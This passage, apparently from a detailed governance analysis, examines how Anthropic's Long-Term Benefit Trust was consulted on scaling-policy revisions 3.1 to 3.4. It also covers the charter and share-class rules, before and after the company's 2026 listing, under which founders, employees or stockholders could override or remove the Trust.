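Anthropic adopted version 3.1 after readers pointed out unclear language. In it, the company specified that the threshold for AI research referred to a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity, and that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. Anthropic credited the readers but did not mention any advice from the trustees.

Version 3.2 is the best evidence that the Trust has some influence, because it gave the trustees their powers over outside review. It was also the only revision that took effect while directors chosen by the Trust were probably a majority of the board. But Vas Narasimhan, whose appointment created that majority, had joined the board less than three weeks before the revision took effect, so drafting had probably begun before he arrived. The idea may have come from the trustees, or from management in response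 to critics of the rules on outside review. In February, Karnofsky had written that the threshold for requiring a review should ideally be lower, and that a later version might change it.

In version 3.3, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic also refined its rules on when to publish an analysis of an individual model. By then Jay Kreps had left the board, so the Trust had lost its majority again.

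Version 3.4, the latest, clarified that a model has not crossed the threshold for AI research if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic argued that the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway improvement. That is a sensible aim, but AI could be doing most of the research without crossing the threshold. Anthropic also now promises to share the full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff, which leaves fewer people who can check whether the public version is misleading. Anthropic did not record the trustees' view of either change.

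### Why is there no public objection?

No trustee appears to have objected publicly to any of the eight revisions. The trustees may have agreed with the changes, or objected in private and perhaps had drafts changed, or the consultation may have made little difference.

It is quite plausible that the trustees agreed with version 3.0. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but changed their minds after studying it, and the trustees may have done the same. The change also gave the trustees the right to approve some Risk Reports. A written opinion from the Trust, dated before the board voted, would be good evidence that they agreed. A later statement of support would be weaker evidence, because trustees who had argued against the change and lost might still defend the company in public.

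Private objections would be normal for a body that can advise the board and elect some of its directors. Trustees may get further by asking for a change to a draft than by criticising the company in the press, and version 3.2 could be the result of such a request. Drafts from before and after the trustees saw the text would show whether it was, if Anthropic kept them. Anthropic could show these to the outside reviewer who checks its compliance with the policy, without publishing them. Bahl and Robinson could also say whether they saw a draft of version 3.0, as far as their duties of confidentiality allow.

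The argument that the Trust had little effect is strongest for the technical changes. Anthropic amended the policy four times in 14 weeks between April and July 2026, when the Trust had three or four members and no known staff. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit* had already concluded that the Trust "won't provide a meaningful check on Anthropic in practice". The commenter relied on press coverage of the directors' duties, so the comment is not evidence about any particular revision. Better evidence would be how many days the trustees had with each draft, whether they asked questions, and whether management ever withdrew or changed a proposal after hearing from them.

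If the trustees supported all eight revisions, nobody knows whether the board would have listened to an objection, so it is hard to distinguish agreement from lack of influence. The trustees probably accepted version 3.0, may well have asked for some of version 3.2, and probably had little to add on the definitions of thresholds in the other updates. Anthropic could remove most of this guesswork by stating in each changelog entry when the trustees received the draft and whether they supported it.

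## How could stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent before the listing?

Until Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, a large enough majority of its stockholders could change the Trust, or take away its powers, without the trustees' consent. Trustees who wanted to oppose the board over a change to the scaling policy would have had to consider this risk to their own position. Anthropic disclosed the stockholders' power in 2023 but not the size of the majority required. The charter specifies the size, which depended partly on whether the company's founders wanted the change.

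### Ways to change the Trust

The Trust's powers come from the charter, the Trust Agreement and several contracts with the company. Morley and colleagues write that all these documents had the same rules for amendments that could materially alter the Trust. They allowed a change in any of these ways:

- The trustees and the directors agreed to it, before the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
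- The trustees and the stockholders agreed to it.
- A supermajority of the stockholders voted for it, with or without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic expected most changes to happen by agreement. In 2023 it did not mention that the trustees and directors would lose the ability to make changes without the stockholders. The time limit makes sense, though, because trustees who had chosen most of the directors could otherwise have worked with them to extend their own powers. The trustees gained the right to elect a majority of the board in November 2024, so any material change after that needed the stockholders' votes.

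Anthropic called the stockholders' power to change the Trust without the trustees' consent the failsafe. Anthropic wanted the Trust to be hard to undo, but thought that people rarely get such an unusual arrangement right on the first try. It planned to raise the required supermajority as the Trust's power phased in, because by then the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher.

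Anthropic has not announced any use of the failsafe. An amendment to the charter would be easy enough to discover, because Delaware sells copies to anyone who asks, but an amendment to the Trust Agreement could stay private.

The charter that Anthropic adopted for the listing may have reduced the Trust's rights, because the trustees now need a board committee's consent to appoint or remove the seventh director. If that rule was new, either the trustees accepted it or the stockholders overrode them. The trustees probably accepted it, since a fight with them just before the listing would have alarmed investors.

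### What the charter required

The forum post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the failsafe clause in full. The charter calls the required level of support the "Transfer Approval Threshold". Stockholders could reach it either by winning a set percentage of all the votes or by winning separate votes of the founders, the earliest investors and later investors.

| | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
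|---|---|---|
| **Overall vote** | At least 75% of all votes | At least 85% of all votes |
| **Group vote:** voting common stock held by the founders | More than half | At least 75% |
| **Group vote:** Series A preferred stock | More than half | At least half |
| **Group vote:** other preferred stock with votes | More than half | At least 75% |

The higher percentages applied starting one year after the "Final Phase-In Date", the date the Trust gained its third board seat. Because that date depended on fundraising, the lower thresholds might have applied until May 2028 if the company had raised money more slowly. The March 2025 charter had the same thresholds.

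Anthropic's description of the failsafe was therefore slightly too favorable. It said the required supermajorities would increase as the Trust's power phased in, but the charter raised them only once, a year after the phase-in had finished. During that year the trustees had the right to elect a majority of the board, but bare majorities of the three groups met the threshold for changing the Trust. The requirement for Series A holders instead fell very slightly, from more than half to at least half.

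The clause excludes non-voting preferred stock, and the overall vote also excludes the Trust's Class T stock. Employees' voting common stock counts in the overall vote but not in the group vote, where the only common stock that counts is the founders'. The charter uses the definition of "founders" in the Voting Agreement, which is unpublished.

The clause sets no minimum holding period, so a stockholder could vote on the Trust's future with shares bought the day before. The holding period that Morley and colleagues mention applies only to stockholders who want to enforce the Trust Agreement.

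#### The directors' part

Stockholders could not amend the charter by themselves, because Delaware law requires the board to adopt an amendment before stockholders vote on it. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* also required at least 75% of the board to support an amendment to the Class T terms.

On a board of four to seven members, two directors can therefore block an amendment but one cannot. On a five-member board, for example, the remaining directors make up 80% of the board if one objects, but only 60% if two do.

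Until Reed Hastings joined in May 2025 as the second director chosen by the Trust, Jay Kreps was its only choice on a board of four. The other three directors made up exactly 75% of the board, which was enough to approve an amendment without him unless the charter counted the empty fifth seat. In that case they made up only 60%, and Kreps could have blocked an amendment alone. From May 2025, the directors chosen by the Trust could have blocked an amendment by voting together, although the trustees could not have ordered them to.

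This makes the Trust's slow appointments look worse, because the stockholders' thresholds were still at their lower level at the time. If the trustees had filled their seats, they would have protected the Trust and gained influence over the company.

### The separate vote of a class of stock

Delaware law gives each class of stock a separate vote on any charter amendment that would change the class's powers or special rights for the worse. The charter cannot remove this vote, even for a class that has no vote on other matters. The Trust holds all the Class T stock, so an amendment that removed its right to elect directors would normally need its consent, even if every other stockholder was in favour.

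It is not obvious how the failsafe could work alongside this rule. The drafters may have built it into the Class T stock. Delaware lets a company make the rights of a class depend on outside events, including other people's decisions. If the Class T stock lost its powers whenever other stockholders reached the threshold, nobody would need to amend the charter, so the class would have nothing to vote on.

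The Trust might also have promised, in the Voting Agreement or elsewhere, to vote for any change that reached the threshold. Or the stockholders might have been able to approve a transfer of the Class T stock, with its rights unchanged, to a new holder. The name "Transfer Approval Threshold" suggests something like this.

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a commentary on that document, identifies part of the problem. It interprets the certificate to mean that the Class T stock lasts until the Trust decides to convert it, and that Anthropic cannot disempower the Trust while the stock exists. It says this reading "seems crazy" because it conflicts with the clause that lets a supermajority make changes, and it leaves the conflict unresolved.

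The reading is less strange than the writer thought, since Delaware's class vote would give the Trust much the same protection anyway. If the reading is right, stockholders could not have used the failsafe to amend the Class T terms against the trustees' wishes and would have needed another route, such as amending the Trust Agreement. The lawyers who designed the arrangement clearly state that a supermajority could act without the trustees, so the charter or one of the contracts probably contains an exception to the Trust's protection.

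Stockholders might also avoid the class vote through a merger. Delaware courts have held that the statutory class vote applies to charter amendments but not to mergers, and a merger can change a company's charter. Careful drafters extend the class's protections to mergers, and Anthropic's lawyers may well have done so.

### Who could block a change?

In November 2025, the share of the overall vote needed to change the Trust rose from 75% to 85%. This lowered the share needed to block a change from just over 25% to just over 15%.

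Only voting shares count toward the threshold. In 2024 Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that Amazon and Google did not own any, so neither could help reach the threshold or block a change. He said the same of the holders of Series B stock, much of which the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had originally bought. Because these investors had no votes, the other stockholders each held a larger share of the vote.

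Anthropic has not published a full breakdown of votes before the listing. Dario Amodei owned about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Prospectus figures in Financial Express show that the seven co-founders each held between 241 and 245 million shares at the end of September 2026, so if 2% is right for Amodei, the seven together owned about 14%.

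The table below is an illustration. It uses 14% for the founders, and the other figures are invented.

| Holder | Shares out of 100 | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | 14 | 20% |
| Employees | 12 | 17% |
| Series A investors | 10 | 14% |
| Other investors with votes | 34 | 49% |
| Amazon and Google | 24 | None |
| Other investors without votes | 6 | None |

In this example only 70 of the 100 shares carry votes, so the founders have 20% of the vote and everyone else has 80%. That 80% would have been enough to override the founders in an overall vote before November 2025, but not afterwards. If Amazon's and Google's shares had carried votes, the founders would have had 14.9%, and everyone else together could have narrowly overridden them even under the later, higher threshold.

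The founders may have held less than 20% of the vote. The Tech Portal put Anthropic's value above $2 trillion when its shares opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading, which implies at least 18 billion shares. The co-founders' 1.7 billion would then be at most about 9.5% of the company. If 30% of the shares had no votes, as in the table, the founders would have had less than 14% of the vote, slightly too little to block an overall vote alone. These estimates are imprecise because the 18 billion probably include shares that did not exist before the listing, and the 1.7 billion include some stock options and other awards that may not have carried votes yet. The founders probably had close enough to 15% to block a change with the support of some employees.

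#### Why the group vote matters more

The group vote required fewer votes in total than the overall vote. From November 2025 it required at most 75% from any group and no votes from employees. In the example, the founders would have needed to cast 10.5 votes, the Series A investors 5 and the other investors 25.5, for a total of 41 of the 70 votes, or about 59%. Before November 2025, just over 41% of the votes could have been enough.

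Stockholders would therefore have needed the overall vote only if one of the three groups refused. If all three agreed, Anthropic's founders and investors could have reached the threshold without any employee votes. From November 2025, employees with 17% could have blocked the same change in the overall vote if they had all voted against it.

The founders had the strongest position in the group vote. Each held about a seventh of the founders' stock. Under the earlier rule, four founders were enough to approve a change. From November 2025, approval required 75%, and five founders had only about 71%, so at least six had to agree. Any two founders could then block a change, so Dario Amodei could have done so with his sister Daniela but not alone.

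The Series A investors might also have protected the Trust. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds AI safety work, led that round in 2021, and the investment documents already provided for the committee that became the Trust. These investors had more reason than most to want the Trust to survive, but they may since have sold their shares to people who cared less about it.

#### Issuing new votes

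A company can weaken a blocking minority by issuing new shares. Suppose that, in the example, Anthropic sold 25 new voting shares to outside investors. The founders would then have 14 of 95 votes, or 14.7%, and could no longer block an overall vote alone.

The Trust might not have received notice of such a sale. The earlier charter required five days' notice only for stock with at least half of the total voting power, and 25 votes out of 95 is only 26%. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* suggests that a 2% threshold might have been better, but leaves open how much it would burden the company. That threshold would probably have covered many ordinary funding rounds, but giving five days' notice of each would not have been much of a burden.

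### Enforcing the Trust Agreement

The company, and groups of stockholders who meet certain conditions, can also enforce the Trust Agreement by asking a court to make the trustees follow it as written. The failsafe, by contrast, lets stockholders change the agreement.

If the trustees accepted shares in Anthropic or stopped electing directors, a group of stockholders could sue, and the court could order the trustees to do their job or, in a serious case, perhaps remove them. Morley and colleagues point out that Delaware's law on purpose trusts permits this kind of enforcement.

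To qualify, stockholders must have held "a sufficient percentage of the company's equity for a sufficient period of time". Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers have published the percentage or the period. Many investors could threaten the trustees with a lawsuit if the requirement were 2% held for one year, but hardly any could if it were 25% held for three years. The holding period makes it harder for a hostile investor to buy a stake and sue immediately.

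The lawyers refer to a percentage of equity, which need not mean voting stock. If the percentage was low enough, Amazon or Google might therefore have been able to join a lawsuit against the trustees, even though neither had a vote under the failsafe. This matters because both have large commercial interests in Anthropic.

The trustees must ensure that Anthropic balances profit with its mission, but people could disagree about what would breach that duty. Stockholders might claim that the trustees had neglected profit by electing directors who kept delaying models. A court would probably defer to the trustees, since they are meant to use their judgement under the agreement. But a lawsuit would take up their time, and Anthropic has not disclosed who would pay for their defence.

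Anthropic itself is less likely to sue, because a lawsuit in its name would normally need the board's support, and the trustees can remove some of the directors.

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* predicted that most of the power of Anthropic and its stockholders over the Trust would come from the unpublished Trust Agreement, particularly from the right to enforce it. The agreement is plausibly the main source of that power, but enforcement is probably a smaller danger than amendment, because a court would be applying rules that the trustees had accepted. If the agreement's amendment clause let a supermajority of stockholders change it without the 75% board vote that the charter required, they could have changed how trustees are chosen and installed people they preferred. The Class T stock would have kept all its rights, and two directors loyal to the Trust could not have blocked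 the change.

### Was the Trust powerless?

Before anyone outside the company had posted the thresholds for changing the Trust, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders might be able to overrule any trustee decision they disliked. Stockholders might not even need to vote, because trustees who knew they could lose their powers might avoid upsetting them. The post suggested that Anthropic kept the details private because they would look bad, and proposed that an outside auditor could read the agreement if the company would not publish it.

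Fortune called the failsafe a "kill switch" in June 2026. It reported on a paper that described Anthropic's structure as a better model than OpenAI's, even though a supermajority of investors could terminate it.

An Anthropic employee defending the Trust in a forum discussion wrote that its Class T shares entitled it to appoint a majority of the board and that this "cannot change without the approval of the LTBT". In a footnote, the employee made an exception for "some extremely difficult amendments to the Trust arrangements" and referred readers to the charter.

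The employee's main statement is wrong without the footnote, because the failsafe exists to allow changes without the trustees' approval. "Extremely difficult" fairly describes an overall vote from November 2025. It is much less accurate for the year before, when a group vote needed only a majority of each group and the Trust had not yet chosen enough directors to be sure of blocking an amendment. The employee also complained that critics had misunderstood who held which shares, which is a reasonable complaint about critics who had counted Amazon and Google.

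Under the charter, investors needed the support of the founders or the employees to change the Trust without the trustees' consent, unless investors held 85% of the votes. The charter apparently also required most of the directors to agree. In the example above, investors have only 63% of the votes. "Kill switch" is therefore misleading if it means that investors alone could have used it.

The original critic also became less worried. After obtaining the charter and trying to work out who held how much stock, the critic tentatively concluded that the thresholds were reasonable, but still wanted Anthropic to publish the Trust Agreement or let a trusted outsider read it.

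Calling the trustees "powerless" is therefore too strong, at least from May 2025, but they were still vulnerable in the kind of dispute the Trust exists for. If they tried to stop the company from loosening the scaling policy, they would probably be opposing the chief executive, who is a founder, and investors who expected to profit from faster releases. Only founders' and investors' votes counted in the group vote. The trustees' best protection was that two founders or two directors might refuse to go along.

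Anthropic's staff had no say in the group vote, but they could have resigned over it. The employee who defended the Trust said that abolishing it without a good replacement was one of the things that would lead them to resign. If many colleagues felt the same, the founders would have had to weigh losing researchers against what they hoped to gain by removing the trustees.

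## Who can override the Trust under the share structure of 2026?

The co-founders and employees can probably override the Trust if they act together, which is one of Mowshowitz's main conclusions from the registration statement. The employees' say comes from a new class of stock that Anthropic created for the listing. The old group vote required the consent of outside investors, who seem to have lost their say.

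### The listing and the new charter

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, as planned (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Broadcom, a chip company that supplies Anthropic, bought about $1 billion of stock on 20 November (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026).

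The new charter is almost certainly in force. In early October, loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again just before the sale closed, because the existing version gave the founders no special votes. Anthropic planned to issue the founders' special share immediately before closing, and a Delaware company cannot issue a class of stock that its charter does not authorise.

Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its registration statement, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). US securities rules require a company to include its charter, which is the first place to check the exact terms of an override. The Trust Agreement matters just as much, because it may contain a separate way to change the Trust.

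### The five classes of stock

Anthropic describes five classes of common stock on the cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | General stockholder matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |
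| T | The Trust | Electing and removing the Class T directors | None |
| F | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company | General stockholder matters, with 50.1% of the votes | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Only Class A shares are for sale to the public, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A Class N share generally turns into a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon's Class N shares give it no vote on general matters, but an unaffiliated buyer of those shares would generally have one. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also uses Class N shares to keep its Public Benefit Fund, which gives money away, from voting.

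Lichtenberg compares the arrangement to those at Mark Zuckerberg's and Elon Musk's companies and at the New York Times. The newspaper is the closest parallel to the Trust, because a family trust there controls the shares that elect most of the directors. But the family also has money invested in the newspaper, whereas Anthropic's trustees are not allowed to own any of the company.

### How the founders use their 50.1%

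The Class F share's votes increase with those of the other stockholders. If they have 10 billion votes, it has about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then sells another billion voting shares, the Class F share has about 11.04 billion votes. Before the listing, Anthropic could have weakened the founders' power to block a change by issuing new shares to other people, but that would not work now.

Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority usually decides how the LLC votes its share. Any four founders can therefore direct 50.1% of the votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* explains. Dario and Daniela Amodei would need two of the others. Some decisions require more than a majority, according to Libnanews. It would make sense for overriding the Trust to be one of them, but it's unclear whether it is.

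If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A stock, subject to a quorum. For example, if three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, and 70% of the Class A votes are in favour, then 70% of the Class F votes are too. A disagreement among the founders would therefore not necessarily block a proposal, because the public stockholders would decide it. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's commentary, praises the rule as one the lawyer would not have thought of.

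The founders can vote their own Class A shares however they like. They hold about 1.7 billion, including some options, which probably brings their combined vote to roughly 55%. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities. A founder who disagreed with Founder LLC's decision could vote personal shares the other way, but that would not change the result where a simple majority is enough.

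The founders' share was a late addition. Legal 500 compared Anthropic's seven drafts of the registration statement and found no such share in the first. Under that draft, the Trust would have elected most of the board and ordinary stockholders would have decided everything else. The founders alone now hold the powers that the first draft gave to ordinary stockholders.

They still cannot outvote the Trust on the Class T directors, because their 50.1% does not apply to those seats. Adding seats to the board would not help them either. Anthropic says the Class T directors will be a majority of the board's authorised members, so a board of nine would need at least five Class T directors.

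### What the employees decide

Class E stock votes only on "certain limited matters", which include overriding the Trust if Mowshowitz is right. The prospectus cover does not list those matters or the majority each one needs, and refers readers to the chapter on Anthropic's capital stock.

He uses the word "overrule", which could mean reversing a single decision, such as the removal of a director, or permanently changing the Trust's powers. The second is more likely, since the 2023 failsafe was a power to change the Trust. If so, the founders and employees could respond to a decision they disliked only by changing the Trust itself, which is a bigger step and harder to defend in public.

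According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic allocates Class E stock almost entirely in proportion to the shares that employees have pledged to charity, so employees do not have equal votes. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, but those who have pledged nothing presumably have few votes or none.

The percentage of Class E votes required for an override could greatly affect how safe the Trust is. As an invented example, suppose 50 early employees have each pledged a million shares and 1,000 later employees have each pledged 10,000. The early employees then have 50 million of the 60 million votes. If an override needs a bare majority, any 31 of them could approve it. If it needs 75%, 45 of them would have to agree, and at 85%, all 50 would have to agree along with 100 later employees.

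Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, might be one of the larger holders of Class E stock. People often call him a co-founder, but Protos notes that he is not a member of Founder LLC. The rule that excludes co-founders from Class E presumably doesn't apply to him, so he could hold the stock if he has pledged shares.

Tying votes to charitable pledges is a sensible way to choose who should help decide the Trust's future. These employees have given up the personal profit on the shares they pledged, and many of them probably joined because they care about the mission. But they still have conflicts of interest, because a higher share price means more money for the charities they support, and protecting the Trust could mean voting against the executives who decide their pay and promotion. A secret ballot would help with the second conflict.

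#### When the employees get their votes

In its October filing, Anthropic planned to authorise the employees' Class E stock on completion of the offering. In the November filing, it moved this to immediately before completion, the same timing as for the founders' Class F share. The change probably closed a short gap in which the Class F share would have existed without the Class E stock.

Employees cannot vote authorised stock, though, until Anthropic issues it to them. If an override needs a Class E vote and nobody holds Class E stock yet, the charter should make the override unavailable. Letting the founders act alone in the meantime would be a serious drafting mistake.

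### Did the 2023 failsafe survive?

The old failsafe cannot have survived unchanged, because its group vote needed the consent of the founders, the Series A investors and the other holders of voting preferred stock, and none of the five classes in the prospectus is preferred stock. Companies normally convert private investors' preferred shares into common stock when they list, so the Series A investors who still own shares presumably vote as Class A stockholders, alongside everyone who has bought shares on the Nasdaq. They no longer have a separate vote to protect the Trust.

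The failsafe's other route, an overall vote of 85%, may still formally exist, but if the Class F share counted, nobody could reach 85% without the founders. The founders would supply 50.1 percentage points and would need another 34.9 from the remaining 49.9, which is about 70% of all the Class A votes, including those of holders who never vote.

The charter in force just before the listing also provides some evidence. loops found nothing in it that let stockholders override the Trust. The Class T share could become ordinary common stock only if the Trust and supermajorities of several classes of stock agreed. loops concluded that any way to dissolve the Trust must be in the Trust Agreement, and presumed that the agreement lets some large majority of stockholders dissolve it.

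This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the older charter's thresholds were enough to remove the Trust. Anthropic may have removed the override from the charter in autumn 2026, or the thresholds may only ever have worked through the Trust Agreement. Either way, a power to end the Trust could still be in a contract the public has not seen, which Anthropic would have had to rewrite to fit the new share classes.

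Anthropic most likely replaced the failsafe instead of abolishing it. The trustees can still lose their powers without consenting, but the employees have taken the investors' place. Libnanews reports that, under the final prospectus, the Class T stock has its own conditions for amendment, separate from the rules on the founders' share. That fits Mowshowitz's reading but does not confirm it.

### An attempt to take away the Trust's majority

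Suppose that in 2027 Dario Amodei, the chief executive, proposes a weaker scaling policy and the board rejects it, 4–3. The four votes against it come from the three directors the Trust elects alone and a fourth it nominated with the consent of the nominating committee. Amodei then asks his co-founders to support a charter amendment that would cut the Trust's seats from four to two.

He needs at least three other founders to agree, or more if Founder LLC has a higher threshold for this kind of decision.

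The board must then adopt the amendment before stockholders can vote on it. If a simple majority is enough, the founders need four directors, and the seventh director has just voted against them. The earlier charter required 75% of the board to support changes to the Class T terms. If Anthropic kept that rule, six of the seven directors would have to agree, because five are only 71%, so at least two of the three directors elected by the Trust alone would have to vote to shrink the Trust. This would protect the trustees better than anything else in the charter, but it is unclear whether Anthropic kept the rule when it listed.

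The Class F share is enough to carry the general stockholder vote, because Delaware's default rule requires a majority of all the votes that stockholders could cast and that share has 50.1%. Public investors could not stop the amendment even if they all voted against it.

The amendment would also remove rights of the Class T stock, so the Trust would normally vote on it separately. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders would not need the trustees' consent as long as enough employees voted with them. If the employees refused, the founders would have to persuade the trustees, who have little reason to agree.

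The founders could not do any of this quietly, because Anthropic is now listed and would have to send its stockholders a description of the amendment at least 20 days before it took effect. Employees, customers and regulators would have that time to object, which is an improvement on the years when Anthropic was private.

Somebody would probably sue as well. Legal 500 mentions two recent Delaware cases about founders' control. Cloudflare's founders are in court because they tried to increase their control seven years after the company listed, and stockholders have challenged a plan to preserve Zuckerberg's control of Meta. Anthropic created its founders' share before it sold any stock to the public, which the lawyer thinks is the right time to do it. An amendment that took board seats from the Trust after the listing would be easier to challenge in court, since investors bought their shares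 on the understanding that the Trust would elect most of the board.

#### The founders' conflict of interest

The founders have more to gain from such an amendment than they did before the listing. When they held perhaps a seventh or a fifth of the votes, removing the Trust would have given most of its influence to other investors. Now the Class F share applies to every director who is not a Class T director, so if the Trust lost its right to elect directors, the founders would presumably choose the whole board.

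If the founders decided to remove the Trust and had enough directors on their side, only employees, voting as holders of Class E stock, could block the removal.

### Who had to agree before, and who must agree now

| | Failsafe, from November 2025 | Since the listing |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustees** | Consent not needed | Consent probably not needed if the founders and employees agree |
| **Founders** | 75% of their voting stock in the group vote, which meant at least six of seven | At least four of seven, and perhaps more |
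| **Employees** | No part in the group vote | Probably a Class E vote of unknown size |
| **Series A investors** | At least half in the group vote | Probably no separate vote |
| **Other private investors** | At least 75% of their voting preferred stock in the group vote | Probably no separate vote |
| **Public investors** | None existed | Class A votes, which cannot outweigh the founders' |
| **Board** | 75%, to amend the Class T terms in the charter | At least a majority to amend the charter, and perhaps still 75% |

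The old failsafe also included an overall vote, which could succeed without the founders if they held less than 15% of the votes. This is almost certainly no longer possible, so the founders can now veto any attempt to remove the Trust. Investors who wanted faster releases could not abolish the Trust by themselves, however many shares they bought.

The Trust's position against the founders is more mixed. Under the old group vote, any two founders could block the change. If a simple majority of Founder LLC is now enough, three founders could object and still lose. The founders also no longer have to persuade the Series A investors, some of whom cared about AI safety long before the company was valuable. In the Trust's favor, employees now have a say, whereas under the group vote they could only threaten to resign.

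Whether this is better for the Trust depends mostly on the threshold for the Class E vote. If the vote requires 75% or 85% of the pledged shares, the employees are probably a better safeguard than the investors were, because fewer of them would profit directly from a weaker scaling policy. If it requires only half, and a few dozen early employees hold most of the votes, the founders would need to convince only a small group they have worked with for years.

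### What happens when the founders leave

The Class F share has no expiry date. According to Libnanews, if there are fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row, a further period of 450 days begins, after which Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it. The share can also end in other ways, including the dissolution of Founder LLC.

Five of the seven founders would therefore have to leave before the countdown starts. If the fifth left on 1 January 2030, the 90 days would end around 1 April 2030 and the 450 days in late June 2031. The founders' company would keep its 50.1% for almost 18 months after that, unless the transition rules reduce its votes sooner.

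Control could also become concentrated before then. According to Financial Express, only continuing founders vote inside Founder LLC, so if only three remained, two of them could direct the Class F share. Mowshowitz expects the share to last until well after the time by which Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world, so the founders would keep their half of the override during the years when the Trust is supposed to matter most.

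Class E stock expires when the Class F share does, so employees would lose their votes too. It is unclear who could then override the trustees. If the power passed to the Class A stockholders, investors would regain the influence they lost at the listing, without founders or employees to restrain them. If it passed to nobody, up to five trustees who choose their own successors would control most of Anthropic's board, and no one could correct a mistake in the Trust's design, which is the situation Anthropic created the failsafe in 2023 to avoid.

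The board would also switch to staggered three-year terms, but apparently only once the founders' votes no longer protect the company from a hostile buyer. KSL reports that most large US companies have abandoned staggered terms in favour of electing every director annually, which makes boards more responsive to stockholders.

| Special shares that remain | Who elects the Class T directors | Who elects the others | Staggered terms? |
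|---|---|---|---|
| T and F (now) | The Trust, subject to the committee's consent for one seat | Founder LLC and the Class A stockholders | No |
| T only | The Trust | Class A stockholders | Yes |
| F only | No such seats | Probably Founder LLC and the Class A stockholders, for the whole board | Probably not |
| Neither | No such seats | Probably Class A stockholders, for the whole board | Yes |

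While the Trust keeps its stock, a hostile buyer could win at most three of the seven board seats, so staggered terms add little protection. They would matter much more without the Trust, because with groups of two, two and three directors, a buyer would need to win at least two annual elections to get a majority.

#### If the Trust loses its stock

The Class T share does not end with the founders' share, but Anthropic has made provisions for the Trust losing it. According to KSL, the company told investors that such provisions "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The Class T share could disappear or pass to a holder who is not bound by Anthropic's mission. If it passed to such a holder, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

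This is a weak substitute for the Trust, which Anthropic created because it thought the directors' duty to the public was not enough by itself. A new holder of the Class T share would presumably fill the same board seats as the trustees do now, but might own a large stake in the company and want its models released as soon as possible.

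## How firmly are the Trust and the policy protected against being undone?

If the Trust lost its stock, the public benefit purpose in the charter would be the main protection left. Under Delaware's default rules, that purpose is easier to remove than the Trust, and the scaling policy is easier to change than either.

### Removing the public benefit purpose

Under Delaware's original 2013 law, a public benefit corporation could drop its purpose only with the approval of two-thirds of every class of shares, including nonvoting shares. That rule would have given the Trust a veto, because it owns all of the Class T shares. In 2015 the legislature replaced the rule with a two-thirds vote of the voting stock, and in 2020 it abolished the special requirement. A corporation can now drop its purpose through an ordinary charter amendment, which the board must adopt and the holders of a majority of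 all the votes must then approve.

A company's charter can require more than a simple majority of stockholder votes, but it is unclear whether Anthropic's does. If it doesn't, the founders can win the stockholder vote alone, because their Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes. They would still need the approval of four of the seven directors.

They could also keep the public benefit form and rewrite the company's purpose. Delaware requires such a company to name at least one specific public benefit, and "wide access to AI" would probably qualify, just as the "responsible development and maintenance" of AI does. Directors would then have to balance profit against wide access, and wide access might be a reason to release a dangerous model sooner.

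The Trust would probably have no separate vote on either change. In a 2024 case about Fox and Snap, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a class of stock gets a separate vote only on changes to rights specific to that class, and the company's purpose is not specific to Class T. Rewriting that purpose might also change the trustees' duties, since Anthropic describes the Trust's purpose as the same as the company's. If the Trust Agreement refers to the purpose in the charter, the trustees would have to pursue the new one.

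| | Scaling policy | Public benefit purpose | The Trust's right to elect directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where it is written** | Voluntary company document | Charter | Charter, with related terms in the Trust Agreement |
| **Directors needed if all seven attend** | 4 | 4, unless the charter requires more | 4, or 6 if Anthropic kept its earlier 75% rule |
| **Stockholders needed** | None | A majority of all votes, which the founders have | The founders and probably the employees who hold Class E stock |
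| **The Trust's part** | Consultation | Probably none, apart from the directors it elects | Consent, unless the founders and employees override it |
| **Minimum public notice** | None before the change takes effect | About 20 days | About 20 days |

The last column assumes that Mowshowitz is right about who can override the Trust, and that no easier route exists in the Trust Agreement.

### Why protecting the Trust does not protect the policy

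Even if changing the Trust required every stockholder's consent, four directors could still quickly rewrite the scaling policy. When the board dropped the pledge to pause in February 2026, it left the trustees' existing powers intact and gave them the right to approve certain Risk Reports.

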